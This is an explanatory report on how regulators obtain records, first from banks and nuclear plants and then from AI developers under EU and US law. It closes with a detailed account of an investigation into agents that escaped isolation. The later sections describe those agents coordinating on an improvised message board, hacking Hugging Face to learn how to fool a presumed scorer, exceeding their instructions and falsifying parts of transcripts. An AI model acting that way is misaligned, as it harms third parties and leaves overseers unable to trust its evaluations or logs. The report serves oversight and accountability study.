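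Bank examiners at Wells Fargo made much the same mistake as the inspectors at Davis-Besse. The bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017 the Comptroller's office published a review of its own supervision, which found that examiners had known by January 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's incentive plans. The examiners raised the complaints with the executive in charge, who said that the bank encouraged staff to complain and dealt with the complaints it received. The review found no record that examiners had then required the bank to investigate the cause. The bank paid its first large penalties over the accounts in 2016.

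Supervisors can also find problems but act on them too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review of the failure that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they had identified.

### What an automated feed can and can't replace

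Regulators of US securities markets also use automated feeds. Brokers and exchanges report each order for shares and options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, including when the order was placed, changed, cancelled or completed. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight, searches market data for signs of manipulation.

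Some practices, such as spoofing, are easier to detect in trading data than in person. A spoofer places large orders that he plans to cancel, to make other traders think that demand has changed. For example, he might offer to buy 50,000 shares, sell 2,000 at the higher price that results, and cancel the large order a second later. A resident examiner sitting near him might notice nothing, but software can find the same sequence 200 times in a month, even if he uses several brokers.

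The software can't establish from the orders alone that the trader meant to cancel them from the start, because honest traders also change their minds. Investigators therefore look for messages in which he explained the plan, or question him and his colleagues. The feed also works only because firms record orders in a standard form, and no such form exists for recording a bank's decision to tolerate a weak risk manager.

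### Does closer supervision change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from banking, where the amount of supervision has varied for reasons mostly unrelated to how risky each bank was.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used one such difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of the supervisors' time. A medium-sized bank may get a lot of attention in a district with few large banks, but much less in New York. The researchers confirmed this with records of supervisors' hours, and compared the largest banks in each district with similar banks in other districts.

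The banks that got more attention from supervisors had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This suggests that supervision reduced risk without doing the banks much harm. But the largest bank in a region may differ from its match in ways the researchers could not measure, such as its importance to local politicians.

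*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by Kandrac and Schlusche, examines a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983 the office that oversaw savings and loan institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and examinations fell sharply. Since the move was not a response to the condition of particular institutions, the researchers could compare the institutions this office oversaw with similar ones in other districts.

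The institutions that lost their examiners grew faster, took more risks, especially in property, and were more likely to fail. The increase in risk-taking is stronger evidence than the failures, which are harder to attribute to the loss of examiners because oil prices collapsed in 1986 and damaged the same region. The study also suggests that experienced examiners are hard to replace, which is a reason to be cautious about rotating them too often.

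The outcome also depends on who does the supervising. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), examined state-chartered banks that federal and state supervisors took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, even though the banks and the rules were the same.

The banks themselves also reported worse asset quality, lower returns and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors. What a company reports therefore depends partly on who will check it, as in Gujarat. More banks failed in states where supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

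These studies measure attention, examinations and strictness, but none of them isolates the effect of stationing an inspector on site. They give good reason to have enough competent supervisors who are willing to give bad ratings. The argument for keeping supervisors on site permanently rests more on practical judgement, and is stronger for a reactor, which has physical equipment to inspect, than for a bank, whose records can be sent to inspectors elsewhere.

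### When inspectors start to think like the company

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests at the public's expense. An examiner may hope for a job at the bank, or come to like its staff and share their assumptions. Permanent teams are especially vulnerable to capture because they need the company's cooperation every day and have wide discretion over what to pursue.

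After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim delivered his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. Employees told him that colleagues deferred to the banks, feared speaking up, and softened their conclusions to reach consensus. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting work at a bank. Beim recommended that the New York Fed encourage dissent and hire people willing to challenge the banks.

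Recordings made two years later suggest that the problem persisted. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, supervisors discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior official considered "legal but shady". After they questioned Goldman about it, one supervisor worried that the firm might take their questions as criticism and disclose less in future.

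He had a point, since supervisors learn more from people who talk freely. But access loses much of its value if supervisors avoid hard questions to preserve it.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings are good evidence of what supervisors said in those meetings, but they come from one examiner at one bank, and she chose when to record.

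Outsiders rarely learn what inspectors find at US banks, because the law keeps most bank supervision confidential. So until a bank fails or an employee leaks information, the public has little chance of noticing a supervisor who puts the bank's interests ahead of the public's.

Regulators have tried several remedies:

- **Limits on postings.** The NRC moves residents after ten years at most. At factories that handle weapons-grade uranium, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also makes them spend at least a week a year inspecting another site.
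- **Limits on relationships.** The NRC discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with them.
- **Limits on new jobs.** Since a 2004 law, senior US bank examiners generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised.
- **Decisions by a wider group.** The Federal Reserve has moved authority over the largest banks towards a national committee, so the team closest to a bank has less control over its rating.

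There is little evidence that these remedies work. In 2025, the NRC gave a red rating to its own measure of residents' experience elsewhere, though Aird attributes this to the government shutdown. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' postings and objectivity. Rules are unlikely to protect objectivity much if the agency applies them unevenly.

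Waiting periods before supervisors can take jobs in banking may address the less important cause of leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for such jobs. Concern for the local economy, which a waiting period does not address, explained more of the leniency, along with a shortage of resources at some agencies.

Keeping supervisors outside a company can stop them from growing too close to it, but can also leave them knowing too little about it. This happened with Northern Rock, a UK mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, whose supervisors did not work inside the bank. The regulator's internal audit in 2008 found that they had paid the bank too little attention, with too few staff and high turnover.

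A second opinion seems the most promising remedy. The alternating examinations revealed a difference in strictness that neither group of supervisors could have seen alone, and at Davis-Besse a colleague who knew more about corrosion might have recognised the danger in the photograph. A regulator could keep a permanent team for its knowledge of the company and send outsiders at random to repeat some of the team's work. This would cost more, and the outsiders would sometimes be wrong, but the permanent team would have to explain any finding it had missed or dropped.

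## What records can governments now demand from AI developers?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than other AI laws to giving regulators the access that nuclear inspectors have. The European Commission enforces it against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can demand the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have. In the United States, state officials mostly get the developer's written description of an incident. The British and American governments also test models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

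The table lists the main legal powers by what an official can obtain. A model's parameters are the numbers set during its training, and an official who has them can run a copy of the model without the developer's help.

| What an official can obtain | Law | When it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's description of an incident | California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Covers few kinds of incident |
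| The developer's description of an incident | New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No logs with the report |
| Documents and other information | EU AI Act, Article 91 | Since August 2026 | The Commission must need them to check compliance |
| Documents, including stored logs | US Federal Trade Commission Act | Long in force | The agency must be investigating a possible breach of the laws it enforces |
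| Documents and training data | EU AI Act, Article 74(12) | In practice, from December 2027 | High-risk systems only |
| Logs | EU AI Act, Article 21 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems only; logs under the provider's control |
| Access to a running model | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Since August 2026 | Documents must have fallen short, or the Commission must be investigating a systemic risk |
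| Source code and parameters | EU AI Act, Article 92 | Since August 2026 | The same as for a running model |
| Source code | EU AI Act, Article 74(13) | In practice, from December 2027 | High-risk systems only, after other checks have failed |

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documents that developers must draw up under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", these documents cover safety tests and serious incidents. The developer must answer by a deadline, and remains responsible if its lawyers give an incomplete or misleading answer.

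A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales above about $4.6 billion, that is more than NHTSA's maximum fine for a series of late crash reports.

Article 91 does not mention evaluation transcripts. The Commission could argue that it needs them to check a developer's summary of a test. The developer could reply that the summary is enough and that thousands of transcripts would expose its trade secrets. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, and whether they cover transcripts is still unsettled.

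*Article 92* of the same text lets the Commission test the model itself if the answers it got under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and in that case it doesn't have to request documents first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the information requests the foundation of enforcement, because the Commission can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model. But the developer supplies that information, and testing the model is the Commission's most direct way to check it.

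Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its model refused 99 percent of requests to help with a cyberattack. The Commission could use the transcripts to check whether the developer had counted half-finished attack plans as refusals. It could use access to the running model to test whether the model still refused when the requests were reworded. It could use the parameters to train the refusals away and find out how much the model would help someone who had stolen it.

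*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand a model's source code and parameters, a connection to the model, and access to the computers that run it. The Commission may also inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The developer must not restrict access in ways that seriously hamper the Commission's tests, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the connection.

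The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as confidentiality requires. Otherwise the developer could study the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But a developer that disputes a result will then have no record of its own to compare with the Commission's.

These rules cover access to the model but do not mention incident tickets, staff messages or interviews, so the Commission would have to seek such records under Article 91. An official with an employee's access to the model could therefore still know less than a resident inspector who attends the meeting where managers decide to release it.

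Developers have less control over confidentiality than Tesla had at NHTSA, where a claim holds until the agency's lawyers rule on it. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object, and the Commission can then set a disclosure date at least a week later.

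In an emergency, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market without first opening proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the evidence must suggest, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday.

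Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because the Act also lets the AI Office send "simple" requests about certain AI systems, and companies may ignore those requests. But according to Mondaq, developers of general-purpose models must provide what the Commission requests under Article 91.

According to Mondaq, the Commission used one set of requests to ask developers how they protect their models, monitor their use after release and arrange independent evaluations. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to the news-agency report *KI-Angriffe*.

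By then the Commission had turned to the more urgent matter of that summer's hacks, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said both developers had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This was better than learning from the press, but the Commission still got its first information from the companies under suspicion.

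The Commission then asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A developer can answer all these questions in its own words. Even an incident count depends on what its staff noticed and chose to call an incident. The Commission may also have asked for logs, but the questions it has described would produce company accounts. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

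In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence because the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. To prove that, the Commission would need to know what staff expected before the tests began. Their messages and risk assessments would probably be more useful for this than the model.

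The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a particular log exists could tell officials to ask for it.

### Data and logs from high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. National authorities check most of these systems. *Article 74*, in the Commission's text, gives the authorities "full access" to the documents and the data the provider used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their work requires.

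Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only if checks based on the documents and data have failed or proved insufficient. These limits protect trade secrets and may not hinder the authorities much, because the code of a modern AI system often reveals less about its decisions than its parameters do. Article 74 does not mention parameters. To find out whether a system favours men, an authority could learn more by submitting a thousand invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex than by reading the code.

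The Act also requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help people identify risks and follow how the system works (Article 12). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19) and give an authority access to them if it makes a reasoned request (Article 21).

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a provider that reported an incident as late as Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 could lawfully have deleted the logs by then. If a customer runs the system on its own computers, the provider may never have had the logs. The authority would have to request them from the customer, which must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

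These logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain all three logging articles and the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 74 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But national authorities have little to use Article 74 on while the test for high-risk systems is delayed.

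The logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 apply to high-risk systems, not to a developer's experiments with a new model. Even after 2027, they will therefore not cover most of what happens inside an AI laboratory. They would probably not have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### What US states receive

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

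A developer must report loss of control of a model or theft of its parameters only if the incident causes death or injury. The developer must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, the developer must report it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

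The report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. This is even less than NHTSA gets after a car crash, because companies must tell NHTSA whether video and other data exist.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The state does not receive the tests behind these summaries. These developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets but must keep the full version for five years, and the attorney general, who enforces the law, could demand it in an investigation.

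New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that the Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already examines banks, so its staff should know how to question what a company tells them. But the Act again requires developers to send them mainly their own disclosures and descriptions.

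Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast, although California also passed auditing laws in 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires the audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's safety plan with its test records, which California and New York don't routinely receive. State officials would still depend on the auditor to tell them what the records contained. If developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat.

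### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents and stored data, answer written questions or send someone to testify. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

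The FTC can obtain records relevant to an investigation, including evaluation transcripts and internal messages, without a law specific to AI. If a developer publicly described an escaped agent as a minor fault while its engineers were calling it an emergency, the difference could be evidence of deception.

The FTC has to suspect a breach of the laws it enforces before it can demand records, and it usually investigates after the harm has happened. It may have little reason to look at a dangerous test if the developer has made no misleading claims. The FTC also normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it has demanded transcripts or accepted written answers instead.

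### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law giving federal officials regular access to AI developers' records. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

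A loss of control could count as an incident even if it caused no death or injury, at least according to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. An escape like the one that ended at Hugging Face might qualify. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports and license the reviewers. A June draft would have given private auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

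The bill could also reduce what states can demand. As introduced, it would stop them from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but she has not released the full text.

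*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes, which would also expand incident reporting. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may not need him. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Other bills deal less directly with records. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, and another that would have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and monitoring AI agents.

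### What governments get by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has no legal power to demand a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release.

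Both companies described this work in September 2025. Anthropic said it had given the two bodies versions of its systems without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and the scores its filters gave to messages. OpenAI said the American testers had found a way to take control of its ChatGPT Agent that worked in about half of attempts, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

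Testing agreements give governments better access in some ways than most of the laws do. Government testers run the model themselves and keep their own transcripts, so they don't have to rely on the developer's account of those tests. Developers may also share more with testers who can't fine them. But developers decide which version to supply and when, and the tests don't show what happened in experiments the developer ran alone. A developer that stopped cooperating would break an agreement but not the law.

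The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord gives officials no legal right to a company's records, though an auditor who works for the company may see them.

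### The Medicare portal breach

Most of these powers are of little use until officials know that something has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after discovering it.

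Similar reporting laws would not have shortened the wait between June and August. The deadlines in California, New York and the EU depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that is slow to read its logs gets more time to report. NHTSA's definition of notice can include a signal that nobody has read. If that definition applied to AI, and OpenAI's logs recorded the access at the time, the reporting period could have begun in June.

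The laws differ more on how long developers have to report an incident after discovering it. New York's 72 hours would have run out before 10 September. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have missed that deadline too. It might have met California's 15-day deadline if it discovered the breach in late August, but the breach probably would not have counted as an incident there unless it led to death or injury.

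In all three places, the developer would have reported to its own regulator, not to Australia. The Australian government may have had its own evidence, because the portal's servers could have logged the visits. But its staff would have had to recognise them among ordinary traffic, with no warning about what to look for. If the servers kept logs for only 60 days, the June entries would have been gone before OpenAI's notice arrived.

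## What did outside investigators learn from OpenAI's logs?

The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission may be able to demand OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face breach, but most of what the public knows about the transcripts comes from three private researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate. Their investigation is a test of how much a developer's logs can add to the developer's own account.

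In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that can use software tools and work unattended, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but some got around both restrictions, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

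OpenAI's first statement left a lot unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing for more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report, and on 29 July OpenAI (2026) added that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. OpenAI and the two groups published separate reports on 26 August.

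### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models free of charge to analyse the logs, which they valued at about $400,000.

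The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises contributed to the behaviour. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

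The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident.

OpenAI set the review period to run from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The review period excluded the spring, when agents in training had begun leaving each other messages, and 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

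The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the terms.

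### Why two days were not enough

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied were unredacted, but they covered only a small part of the incident.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Messages between agents | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | How agents reasoned, but not how well they coordinated |
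| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | Who wrote most of the messages, and how the main projects developed |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the main message board the agents had improvised. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

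OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had picked these with a simple search for every agent that had used the main board. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

There's no sign that OpenAI chose the first batch to mislead anyone. Its keyword search had the same weakness as Tesla's search for complaints about red lights. After the first visit, the investigators offered to publish with the gaps clearly described, and OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take longer. If they had stopped there, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

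The missing transcripts also led the investigators to misread the ones they had. The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages, and they at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

### How the findings compare with OpenAI's account

The investigators' clearest addition was the number of agents involved. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. In its technical report, OpenAI writes of a "collective" of agents but doesn't give their number in the narrative. The number matters because hundreds of agents acting together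 would be a different problem from a few stray ones.

The two reports mostly agree on the sequence of events. OpenAI puts the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at 9:41 on 10 July and the first command an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 the next day. Wijk and colleagues give about 9:40 and about 16:00. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both reports rely on OpenAI's logs, OpenAI drew on the investigators' work, and the investigators took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

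The investigators write that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two accounts.

The investigators could establish less about the models. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) described the unnamed model in OpenAI's first disclosure as "pre-release", which suggests a release would follow. OpenAI now says it never intended to release the model. The investigators established that this model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, for about 5 percent. But they had to rely on OpenAI's account of its plans for the unnamed model. They also did not examine whether that model influenced later products, for example by generating their training data.

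### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The investigators' most important correction concerns why the models attacked Hugging Face. Soon after the attack, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said the models had done it to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

According to the investigators, many of the exercises were impossible because the specified flaw did not give access to the hidden code. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without solving the exercises. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

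As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the codes, so they broke into another company largely to get around a check that did not exist. Anyone with only Hugging Face's records would probably have missed this, because those records would show what the agents took but not what they believed about OpenAI's scorer.

OpenAI's account of the agents' motive seems incomplete rather than false. The investigators had an AI model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

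The difference affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If agents are trying to get the answers, OpenAI could put the answers out of reach. Agents trying to fool the scorer are a more serious problem, because a developer relies on its scores to decide whether a model is safe.

Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises cannot be solved as intended. OpenAI's technical report is more informative because OpenAI could check its own past results. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

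### What the agents knew, and what they hid

OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The investigators could also read what the agents wrote about those actions as they worked. Many agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

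At least one agent refused to take part. The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did it.

An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing in this case to the internal messages that lawyers read at Cruise, though it does not prove what caused the agent's behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report explains whether they do. The investigators considered the false passages they found small and obvious but could not rule out more convincing ones, so investigators need a way to test whether logs are genuine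 as well as access to them.

The two reports agree that the agents were trying to deceive automated checks and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The investigators found a few exceptions, including agents that submitted malicious changes at Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions.

### What the public still has to take from OpenAI

OpenAI's report is the main public source on how the company handled the warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

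In early July the agents' activity took down an internal system, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face within days. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until about a week after they had broken in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

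OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the existence of the message board was "not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for handling incidents, although the staff on call had known about it since the June alert. A regulator couldn't learn from agent transcripts how far up the company that information went, just as video of the Cruise crash couldn't show which managers knew about the dragging. The regulator would need staff messages, incident tickets and interviews with the people who decided to continue.

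OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. They may well have done careful work, but OpenAI chose them, as Cruise chose Quinn Emanuel.

OpenAI also makes claims that outsiders could check only by running new tests. It reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products, but it doesn't say which model it tested. It also says its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators could not test the first claim on the main model, and the agreement excluded safeguards anyway.

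Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. So the agents had not simply misunderstood an unclear request. But the investigators summarise the instructions without giving the full text, so readers can't judge the wording.

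### More logs than anyone could read

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A person would need about 150 hours to read three million tokens of ordinary English. If the transcripts averaged that length, reading all 1,300 would take about a hundred people a year.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

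Some of the mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-looking label, and the model summarising the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues worried that the summaries might be too charitable in general. They saw no evidence that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

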